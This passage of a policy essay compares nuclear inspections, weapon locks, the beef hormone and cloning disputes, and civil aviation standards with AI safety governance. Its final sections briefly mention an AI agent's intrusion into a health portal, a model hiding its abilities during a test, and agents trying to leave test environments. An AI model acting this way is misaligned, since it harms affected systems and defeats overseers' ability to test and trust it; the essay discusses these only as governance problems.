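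Staffing the monitoring posts raised the same problem. Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, describes Soviet delegates asking how they could be sure that international staff would not cover up Western cheating. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. The difference between the two political systems therefore made the technical problem harder, because an open country gives up less by admitting inspectors than a secretive one.

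The best evidence against a purely technical explanation is that the Joint Chiefs' first condition for supporting the limited treaty was an extensive programme of underground tests. They would probably have opposed a comprehensive ban even with perfect detection, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate. More accurate science could well have led to a signed comprehensive treaty in 1963, because the governments were only a few inspections apart, but Senate approval was much less likely. The technical dispute and the wish to keep testing seem to have blocked the comprehensive ban together.

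Scientists could estimate the chance of detecting a five-kiloton test, but they could not have settled the whole dispute, because governments had to decide what chance was good enough. That decision depended on how much the other side could gain from an undetected test. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, complained in 1960 that the West was "ultraconservative" in the inspections it demanded. Even so, an estimate of several hundred suspicious earthquakes a year gave treaty opponents a much better argument than an estimate near zero would have.

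### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

While American officials were arguing about inspections, they were also trying to make Soviet weapons safer. They had begun fitting their own nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too, so they wanted the Soviets to have similar locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech.

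The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that wanting to help a rival is not enough, because the kind of technology affects whether a country can share it safely. The first locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers who knew the general idea could design their own, so the Americans did not have to reveal how their bombs worked. More complex safety systems require experts from both countries to work closely together, which can expose weapon designs. In those cases, scientists need time to build trust.

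Secrecy prevented similar help later. China asked for the technology in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun working together on nuclear security, but accusations of Chinese spying ended those exchanges. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not share its own locks. By then the locks were built deep into American weapons, so explaining them could have revealed too much. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Chinese regulators had a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

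RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example to AI. The United States might again want to help a competitor with safety out of self-interest, but that help could also make Chinese AI more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss incident reports and risk management procedures. This would protect secrets but rule out the close technical work that Ding considers necessary for complex systems.

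RAND also concludes from the history of the locks that earlier contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible. Specialists now have less of that contact, even on nuclear security. China and the United States opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Specialists from the two countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

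## Hormones in beef and human cloning

Better seismometers eventually narrowed the dispute over nuclear tests. Research did much less to settle two other disputes, in which governments disagreed mainly about what to protect. The European Union bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, while the United States considers such beef safe. At the United Nations, nearly every government opposed cloning a human being to produce a child, but four years of talks ended without a treaty against it.

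### Why Europe banned hormones in beef

Cattle farmers use growth hormones because treated animals grow faster on less feed and produce leaner meat. The United States has allowed them since the 1950s. *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson and Hanrahan, 2012), a study for the US Congress, reports that about 90 per cent of cattle on American feedlots received them by 2012. The dispute concerns six hormones. Oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in cattle and people, while zeranol, trenbolone acetate and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic.

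European opposition grew in the 1970s, after reports that French veal producers were illegally using another synthetic hormone, DES. Consumers feared a link between the hormone and hormonal irregularities reported among Italian adolescents. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, restricted hormones in 1981 and in 1988 agreed to ban all use of them for growth. Vets could still give animals natural hormones as medicine. From 1 January 1989 the ban also covered imported meat, and the United States responded with 100 per cent duties on European goods worth about $93 million a year.

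### The 1995 vote in Rome

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies, writes international food standards. The agencies' expert committee had reviewed the hormones in the late 1980s and found them safe if farmers followed good practice. Codex then prepared standards for five of the six, all but MGA. It judged that the three natural hormones needed no limits because human bodies also produce them, and it proposed maximum residue levels in meat for zeranol and trenbolone acetate (University of Reading, *Food Law News*, 1997).

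Governments met in Rome in July 1995 to decide whether to adopt these standards. The Europeans asked to wait for a scientific conference that the European Commission was organising for later that year. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995) recorded three close votes at the meeting, including one on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
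|---|---|---|---|
| **Postpone the decision on growth hormones** | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| **Adopt the growth hormone standards** | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| **Postpone the decision on bovine somatotropin** | 33 | 31 | 6 |

The United States requested a secret ballot for the vote to adopt the growth hormone standards. If two countries had switched from yes to no, the result would have been a tie. The earlier public vote on postponement didn't follow the usual alliances. China, Iran and the United States voted against postponement, while India and Russia voted with the Europeans for it.

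The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the commission's promise to be more open. The observer also said that the decision cast doubt on the value of Codex standards, and that the Community might reconsider taking part. The Netherlands, Sweden and Finland distanced themselves from this threat, and Britain distanced itself from the whole statement.

At the same meeting, governments overwhelmingly agreed that Codex should rely on sound science. The European countries shared this view, but they wanted to change a set of principles on how far Codex could also consider "other legitimate factors" that matter to consumers. The commission adopted the original principles, and Spain recorded the Europeans' opposition.

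### How trade law raised the stakes

Codex standards are voluntary, as a British minister told Parliament that October (Hansard, 1995). But six months before the vote, a new WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health had made them much more important. Under this agreement, as under the one on technical barriers to trade, a rule that conforms to an international standard is presumed lawful. A country can choose stricter rules, but it must base them on a risk assessment.

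The Codex vote therefore gave the United States a stronger legal argument against the European ban. It also gave European governments a reason to oppose standards they might otherwise have ignored. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that this link to trade law changed how Codex worked. Its members had once resembled a club of senior food safety officials who set standards by consensus. After 1995 they increasingly decided by vote, with possible trade disputes in mind.

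A similar vote in 2012 supports this account. Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67. This time the EU asked for the secret ballot. The US agriculture department (USDA, 2012) reported that American officials were pleased with the result but said voting should be a rare exception to consensus.

### What the WTO decided in 1998

The United States and Canada challenged the hormone ban at the WTO in 1996. The following year, a three-person panel ruled against Europe on three grounds. Europe appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body reversed two of the findings in January 1998.

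In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that national rules have to match Codex standards. It decided that a government may choose a higher level of protection, rely on a respected minority of scientists, and regulate a risk without proving that it exceeds some minimum size. But a risk assessment must reasonably support the rule, and Europe had no assessment that did.

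Europe had submitted studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but these did not examine the small residues left in meat from treated cattle. For MGA, Europe had no risk assessment. The United States and Canada had their own material on MGA but declined to submit it, saying it was confidential.

One scientist, Dr Lucier, told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of these cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with hormones as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 people with cancer in the EU, which had 371 million inhabitants. Since the estimate was for women, about 190 would be a better figure. The Appellate Body gave Lucier's estimate little weight because it didn't come from a study of hormone residues in meat.

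Even if everyone had accepted Lucier's estimate, governments could still have disagreed about the ban. One government could reasonably consider a one-in-a-million risk negligible, while another could refuse to accept it for the sake of cheaper beef, particularly if shoppers could not tell which meat came from treated cattle. Standards committees face the same kind of value choice when they decide how much bias to allow in a hiring tool.

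### Twenty years to reach a compromise

The WTO gave Europe until May 1999 to comply. The European Commission's *Hormones in Bovine Meat*, a background paper from about 2001, describes how the Commission paid for 17 new studies and asked its scientific committee for a full risk assessment. In April 1999 the committee unanimously concluded that oestradiol could start tumours and help them grow. It could not estimate the size of the risk or establish a safe level for any of the six hormones, and it was most worried about children before puberty.

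Europe kept the ban, and the WTO then allowed the United States to impose duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada on goods worth C$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU made its ban on oestradiol permanent and its ban on the other five hormones provisional. In 2008 another WTO ruling allowed the United States to keep its duties and the EU to keep its ban.

The two sides reached a compromise in 2009 that didn't require either to change its mind about hormones. The EU agreed to admit beef from untreated cattle duty-free, up to 20,000 tons a year for three years and 45,000 tons in the fourth, according to the USTR (2009), the US government's trade office. The United States ended its extra duties in 2011.

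Other countries could also use this quota, and by 2019 American farmers were supplying only about 13,000 tonnes of it. The EU then agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phasing in the change over seven years. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, said the agreement did not change European standards for imported beef.

This kind of arrangement only works if the importer can check what it is buying. In the late 1990s, studies for the European Commission found hormone residues in American beef that exporters had sold as hormone-free. The EU added import conditions in 1999, and the Commission later reported that American controls had improved considerably. Both sides could keep their own rules about hormones, but they had to agree on how to certify untreated cattle.

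### Precaution, science or protecting farmers

Many Americans saw the ban as protectionism presented as a health rule. Some evidence supports this view. Europe was paying to store large beef surpluses in the 1980s, so it had little use for drugs that increased production. Johnson and Hanrahan also report that many European cattle farmers supported the import ban partly because they worried about cheaper foreign beef.

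While it banned hormones in beef, the EU allowed farmers to give piglets carbadox, a feed additive that a UN expert committee had described as a known carcinogen. The WTO panel pointed out that the EU had a surplus of beef but not of pork, and inferred that the hormone ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body agreed that the EU had not justified treating carbadox differently, but it rejected the panel's inference. European farmers had to obey the hormone ban too, so they lost a cheaper way to produce beef. The Appellate Body also found evidence of deep public anxiety about cancer, smuggled veterinary drugs and the quality of meat.

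The two sides also disagreed about the science. The EU's scientific committee criticised the assumptions behind the UN experts' conclusion that the hormones were safe. Secrecy made the disagreement harder to resolve. The European Commission said it had repeatedly asked the United States and Canada for the data behind their approvals and had received nothing.

But new evidence had little effect on policy. The Independent reported that EU agriculture ministers kept the ban a month after a panel of independent scientists had found five of the hormones safe under prescribed conditions. Only Britain wanted to lift it. When the EU's scientific committee reached the opposite conclusion in 1999, American officials didn't change their position either.

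Precaution therefore seems to have been the main reason for the ban. European governments were willing to act on a possible risk that nobody could measure, while American officials wanted stronger evidence before restricting a useful product. Farmers' interests probably made the ban easier to keep, because Europe had too much beef and lost little by giving up the extra production. The three explanations are hard to separate completely, since a government with a beef shortage might have needed more evidence of harm before banning hormones.

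### A cloning ban that almost everyone supported

To clone an embryo, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from another person's cell. In reproductive cloning, they would implant the embryo in a womb, where it might develop into a child with nearly the same genes as that person. In research cloning, which diplomats usually called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo to study or treat disease, and this destroys the embryo.

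France and Germany started the UN talks in 2001. They wanted an international treaty to ban human cloning, according to the *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group. The UN set up a committee for this purpose, and the committee's official title mentioned only reproductive cloning. A treaty limited to reproductive cloning should have been fairly easy to agree on. CBS News reported in December 2003 that almost all of the UN's 191 members supported banning the cloning of human beings.

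By then governments had split between two drafts. Costa Rica and the United States wanted a treaty against all human cloning, including for research. About 50 other countries, most of them developing, supported this position, as did the Catholic Church. Belgium proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning that would have let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. Britain, China, France and Japan supported this approach. The Washington Times (2003) noted that the draft the United States supported was stricter than American law.

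Both drafts would have banned reproductive cloning, but the Legal Committee, where all UN members are represented, did not vote on either. On 6 November 2003, Iran proposed a two-year delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference. The motion passed by a single vote, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* page. Belgium had proposed one of the drafts but spoke for the delay. It may have preferred waiting to the risk that Costa Rica's draft would win.

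The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year in December, after Costa Rica found it didn't have enough votes for its own draft. Revised versions of both drafts came back in 2004. Belgium's draft now required countries to control other forms of cloning but didn't require a ban. The dispute continued, and in November the committee gave up on a treaty and started work on a non-binding declaration, using a text from Italy.

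| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 November 2003** | Legal Committee postpones the treaty talks | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| **18 February 2005** | Legal Committee recommends the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| **8 March 2005** | General Assembly adopts the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

### The 2005 declaration

The declaration calls on governments to ban every kind of human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". That wording lets each government decide whether research cloning is incompatible with human dignity. South Africa's representative thought the ambiguity was deliberate, and argued that because research cloning aimed to protect human life, it could be consistent with the declaration. Britain's representative voted against the declaration, fearing that people would read "human life" as including embryos.

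Vague wording helped attract signatures to the AI summit declarations, but it didn't produce consensus on cloning. Governments had argued for years about the point the text left unclear, and both sides cared how others would interpret it. Spain suggested that "human being" would be clearer than "human life". Costa Rica's representative blamed the lack of consensus on a small group of countries that had rejected any mention of human life.

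Eighty-four countries, or 44 per cent of the UN's members, voted for the declaration. Britain, China, India, Japan and South Korea voted against it, and all five said they would continue to allow research cloning or that their policies would not change. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reported that Belgium did not consider itself bound by a text that had passed so narrowly. The declaration was not legally binding, but a large consensus would have given it more political influence.

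The voting record suggests that values mattered more than rivalry. China and Britain voted the same way, and the United States voted with Ethiopia, Uzbekistan and Costa Rica. Of the 25 EU members, ten voted for the declaration, 14 voted against, and Greece was absent. Even France and Germany, which had started the talks together, voted on opposite sides.

The main disagreement was also about values, since everyone knew that research cloning destroys embryos. Uganda's representative opposed this because of the sanctity of human life, and Nigeria's objected to sacrificing one life to help another. South Korea's representative argued that the same research respected human dignity by relieving suffering. The United Nations (2005) record of their statements contains little argument about the science. One practical reason to ban research cloning as well was that a laboratory that can clone embryos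 for research could also implant one, which would make a ban on reproductive cloning alone harder to enforce.

### How a shared aim can fail to produce a rule

The cloning talks show that governments may fail to write down even what they already agree on. They probably would have agreed on a treaty against reproductive cloning if they had not disagreed about research cloning. By the test used for the other cases, the difference in values therefore blocked the treaty. Britain's representative blamed governments that would not accept that other countries might allow research cloning under strict controls. Singapore's representative said those governments had "hijacked" the original initiative.

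Their refusal may have been reasonable. An incompletely theorized agreement lets people support the same rule for different reasons, but everyone has to be willing to leave the remaining disagreement open. That is difficult for a government that believes research cloning kills human beings, because it might see a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning as international approval of research cloning.

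The outcome depends on how each side ranks the alternatives. Suppose Britain prefers the narrow ban to no treaty, and no treaty to a total ban. If Costa Rica, which wants a total ban, would rather have no treaty than the narrow ban, the two can't agree on either draft. But if Costa Rica would accept the narrow ban over no treaty, its refusal is a bargaining tactic, and it might give way later. The record fits both possibilities. Supporters of a total ban accepted a weak declaration instead of the narrow treaty, but some of them, including Nigeria and Libya, described it as a step towards a stronger one.

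Norway's own law prohibited both kinds of cloning, so it had no domestic reason to oppose a total ban. But its representative voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus and didn't reflect the views of all countries. A government can therefore hold strict values at home without making them a condition of an international agreement.

In the hormone dispute, governments agreed that meat should be safe and that science should guide food standards. Codex standards could have helped countries that allowed hormones without affecting those that didn't. But once trade law gave the standards legal weight, European governments had reason to see them as a challenge to their ban. A narrow majority then adopted the standards over the objections of a minority that included some of the world's richest importers.

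Europe kept its ban despite the majority vote in Codex, a WTO ruling and years of American duties. The vote made it harder for Europeans to regard Codex as a neutral technical body, but it didn't start the dispute. The ban was already six years old, and a unanimous decision to wait would probably not have ended the dispute.

Requiring consensus has a drawback too, because it lets a minority block a standard that most countries want. In 1995, Codex voted by a margin of two to put off its decision on limits for bovine somatotropin. In 2012, governments were still arguing about the same limits and had not adopted them.

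## Civil aviation rules among rival states

Codex had no good way to deal with a government that lost a vote and kept its own rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel, also adopts standards by majority vote, but it lets a member that disagrees formally declare that its own rules differ. The United States, China, Russia and every EU country belong to ICAO.

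### How ICAO writes its standards

Delegates from 52 countries negotiated ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in late 1944, but they could not agree on commercial rights. The United States, whose airlines had done well during the war, wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to regulate services. According to ICAO's history of the conference, even telegrams between Roosevelt and Churchill failed to break the deadlock. Meanwhile, ten technical subcommittees drafted safety rules in a few weeks. Two close allies had more trouble agreeing on commercial rights than a much more varied group of countries had drafting common technical rules.

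Those rules became annexes to the treaty. There are now 19, on subjects such as pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation, and ICAO can amend them without renegotiating the treaty. A commission of 19 aviation experts consults airlines, industry and labour groups, then recommends a standard to the ICAO Council, which consists of 36 governments elected by ICAO's members. At least 24 of those governments must approve it. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members object.

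ICAO members promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and each applies the standards through its own law. ICAO can't fine a government that fails to do this, so the main incentive to comply is access to other countries. Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), each state controls its own airspace, and a foreign airline needs permission to run scheduled flights there. States must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, but only if the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards.

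Governments also gain directly from many of the rules. If a pilot and a foreign air traffic controller use different signals, people from both countries are in danger, and neither government benefits from secretly changing its signals. The treaty does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, so rivals could accept it without limiting their air forces.

### Declaring a difference

Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended an existing standard. The Council then informs every other member.

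Suppose a country lets airline pilots work until 67, while ICAO's limit for international flights is 65. Once the country declares the difference, other states can bar its 66-year-old pilots from their airspace. States must also publish significant differences in their official guides for pilots, and ICAO makes airlines responsible for knowing them.

This lets governments disagree openly without leaving the system or blocking a standard for everyone else. It would suit AI tests in which countries accept the same method but set different limits. However, it relies on states to report themselves, and a government that saves money by neglecting aircraft inspections has little reason to do so.

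### Audits and airline bans

ICAO therefore began compulsory safety audits in 1999. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines. They check whether a state has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing the problems it finds. Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, notes that significant declared differences may also prompt questions in an audit.

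ICAO publishes its most serious findings but leaves other governments to act on them. Since 1992 the United States has assessed foreign aviation authorities itself. If an authority fails, the airlines it oversees can't add new services to the United States. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

Thailand's failed audit had lasting consequences for its airlines. In 2015 ICAO found that Thai officials had not properly checked the airlines they licensed. Japan and South Korea blocked new routes by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but Thailand did not regain the top American rating until 2025.

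Politics can be hard to separate from safety in these decisions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register, although under the convention an aircraft can't be validly registered in two countries. The EU banned 21 Russian airlines, citing safety. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council that year but remained a member of the organisation.

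### Why the Soviet Union joined in 1970

The Soviet Union sent a delegation to the 1944 conference, then recalled it before it arrived. Officially, it objected to the presence of Switzerland, Spain and Portugal, which it considered hostile. *The Skies that Bind* (Nicklin, 2009), a thesis on aviation in communist Europe, cites the historian Betsy Gidwitz, who suspected that the real reason was fear of American influence. The United States had the most aircraft and the greatest capacity to build more. The other delegates left a Council seat empty in case the Soviet Union changed its mind.

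The Soviet bloc's flying practices were similar to ICAO's, even though the Soviet Union had not joined. Nicklin found a 1948 report from the American embassy in Prague that described only a few differences between Eastern European practices and ICAO's. This may be partly because Czechoslovakia and Poland were founding members of ICAO and stayed in it under communist rule. But the systems were not fully compatible. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct air route in 1966, they had to write down operating details that Soviet membership in ICAO would have settled.

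The Soviet Union had objected to the cost of replacing its equipment to meet ICAO standards, but it finally joined the organization on 14 November 1970. By then its airliners were more competitive, and it wanted to take part in dealing with hijackings, which had become a serious problem for its airline, Aeroflot.

The Soviet Union kept its political objections when it joined the treaty. It declared that the treaty's definition of territory was outdated because it covered protectorates and mandates, and that the membership rules were discriminatory, according to a record kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Neither objection concerned how aircraft should fly, so the Soviet Union could maintain both and still apply the technical standards.

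### Which government represented China

China's entry was late for a different reason, a dispute over which government represented it. The Nationalist government signed the convention in 1944 and ratified it in 1946. After the communists took power in Beijing in 1949, the Nationalists, by then in Taiwan, still claimed to represent China. The ICAO Council recognised Beijing's representatives on 19 November 1971, less than four weeks after the UN General Assembly did.

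Beijing accepted the convention on 15 February 1974 but attached two conditions. Foreign aircraft on non-scheduled flights had to get permission before entering China, and the treaty's procedure for settling disputes must not infringe Chinese sovereignty (WIPO's record of China's membership). China has sat on the Council ever since (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Relation with International Civil Aviation Organization*, 2003, and later election results). In 2025 members re-elected it to the group of leading air transport states (Luo, *China re-elected as Category One member by global civil aviation body*, 2025).

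In both countries, politics determined the date of entry, while most of the technical rules already existed. Something similar could happen with AI tests. The Chinese company Z.ai already reports results on a cyber test that CAISI uses, although China is outside the network of government testing institutes.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Even governments that follow the same standards can disagree about whether an aircraft is safe. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

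| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Allowed it to return |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | 11 March 2019 | December 2021, with passenger flights from January 2023 |
| **European Union** | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| **United States** | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

China grounded the model first, pointing out that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the design, said at first that it had no basis for grounding the model. It changed its position when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly.

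The authorities disagreed mainly about how much evidence they needed before acting. Better data helped end that disagreement within days, but data alone could not determine how much risk to accept in the meantime. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software.

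The United States and China were in a trade war when China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, so some people suspected a political motive. But Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU also grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so rivalry is a poor explanation for how quickly China acted. It might explain more of the long delay before the MAX returned to Chinese service, though the pandemic had also reduced demand for flights and Chinese regulators had asked for technical changes.

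The crashes damaged trust between allies too. European officials had relied heavily on the FAA's approval, and the FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then insisted on doing its own review of the changes to the MAX. Chinese and European experts joined an international panel that the FAA set up to examine how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. The panel concluded that the FAA had not fully understood the software. Rivals can apparently investigate a failure together even when they don't accept each other's decisions.

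### The slow approval of China's C919

China approved the C919, a passenger jet from the state-owned manufacturer COMAC, in September 2022. The aircraft competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. Neither the FAA nor EASA had approved it by November 2026.

The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise a visiting foreign aircraft's airworthiness certificate if it meets ICAO standards, but doesn't oblige them to accept the aircraft's design for registration in their own country. A European airline that wants to register a C919 needs EASA to accept the design. Accepting it means relying partly on foreign officials' judgement, as mutual recognition for self-driving vehicles does.

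People quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) said that EASA's pilots were finishing their flight tests in July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks. They could not say when approval might come. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described the process as taking several years.

Slow approval may protect Airbus by keeping a competitor out of Europe. Rivalry went further in 2025, when the United States temporarily restricted exports of engines and other parts for the C919. But the delay may also hurt Airbus. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported claims that Airbus deliveries in China were late because Europe was slow to approve the C919. EASA also has technical reasons for care, because COMAC has little experience of Western certification and the MAX had shown the danger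 of relying on another authority's work. The public evidence doesn't show how much each reason matters.

Some countries trust Chinese approval more readily. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of COMAC's smaller C909 jets on more than 20 routes. Air China flies the C919 to Mongolia. European approval would still open more markets, as a Malaysian airline executive says in Chen (2026), *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*. So although regulators share minimum standards, their approvals are not equally accepted abroad.

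### Where the comparison with AI holds

In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), scientists from several countries, including China and the United States, argue that rivals can share safety work that gives nobody much of a competitive advantage. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The scientists suggest that AI developers could do the same with some risk evaluations, risk management standards and verification methods.

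Boeing and Airbus are based mainly in allied countries, and regulators require them to report safety problems, so their cooperation doesn't show that American and Chinese AI developers would share information voluntarily, or that their governments would allow it. Soviet and Chinese membership of ICAO is better evidence that rival states can cooperate, but those states had incentives to cooperate that are weaker in AI.

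Aviation differs from AI most clearly in its dependence on access to foreign territory. An airline needs French permission and a French airport to fly from Shanghai to Paris, but a developer can publish a model's weights without any foreign government's permission. Governments can still exclude commercial AI services, but this threat is weakest between the two main rivals, the United States and China, because their developers do much less business in each other's countries than airlines do.

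It is also harder to know **who is responsible** for an AI system than for an aircraft. Every aircraft on an international flight carries marks showing its nationality and registration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports progress on similar credentials for AI agents, but compliance with identification norms is uneven. Watermarks and other methods for tracing a model can help, though people can get round them.

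**AI failures are often hard to see.** When an airliner crashes, the airline and the government soon know. OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal. A hacking victim may never learn that the attacker used AI, and a model that hides its abilities during a test leaves no obvious sign that it did so.

Crash investigators can examine an aircraft's flight recorders and broken parts, and they usually find a cause that engineers can fix. AI developers may have detailed logs of what a model did and still be unable to explain why. But unlike crash investigators, they can run the same model thousands of times under similar conditions. If somebody has altered a downloaded model and run it privately, there may be no logs and no original model to test.

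Aviation has also become safer by learning from crashes, but governments can't safely wait to learn from an AI-assisted biological attack. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend preparing for such attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### What incident reporting could add

The 2026 Singapore Consensus applies the aviation comparison more specifically to accident data. It proposes shared systems for reporting AI incidents, which could reveal some hidden failures and help developers avoid repeating them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published an account of attackers who had used its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. Anthropic could report this because the attackers were using its own service. If they had downloaded a model instead, its developer might not have seen the attacks at all.

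The Chicago Convention's procedure for accident inquiries could be adapted to AI incidents. After a serious accident involving a foreign aircraft, the state where it happened holds the inquiry, and the state of registration may send observers and receives the findings. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials could lead the inquiry with American observers present, and the developer could supply the relevant logs. The two governments would first have to define a reportable incident, which they haven't done publicly for the US–China channel.

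A common definition would matter for statistics too. Suppose AI agents cause 100 serious intrusions a year and companies detect and report 15 of them. If better monitoring raises reports to 30 the next year, the systems may look twice as dangerous even though they still cause 100 intrusions. Regulators would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and how companies looked for failures.

Reports of near misses could be more useful than reports of disasters, because they leave time to act. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. An AI version could include an agent's failed attempts to leave its test environment. Developers would probably accept such a system more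 readily from their own government than from a rival's.
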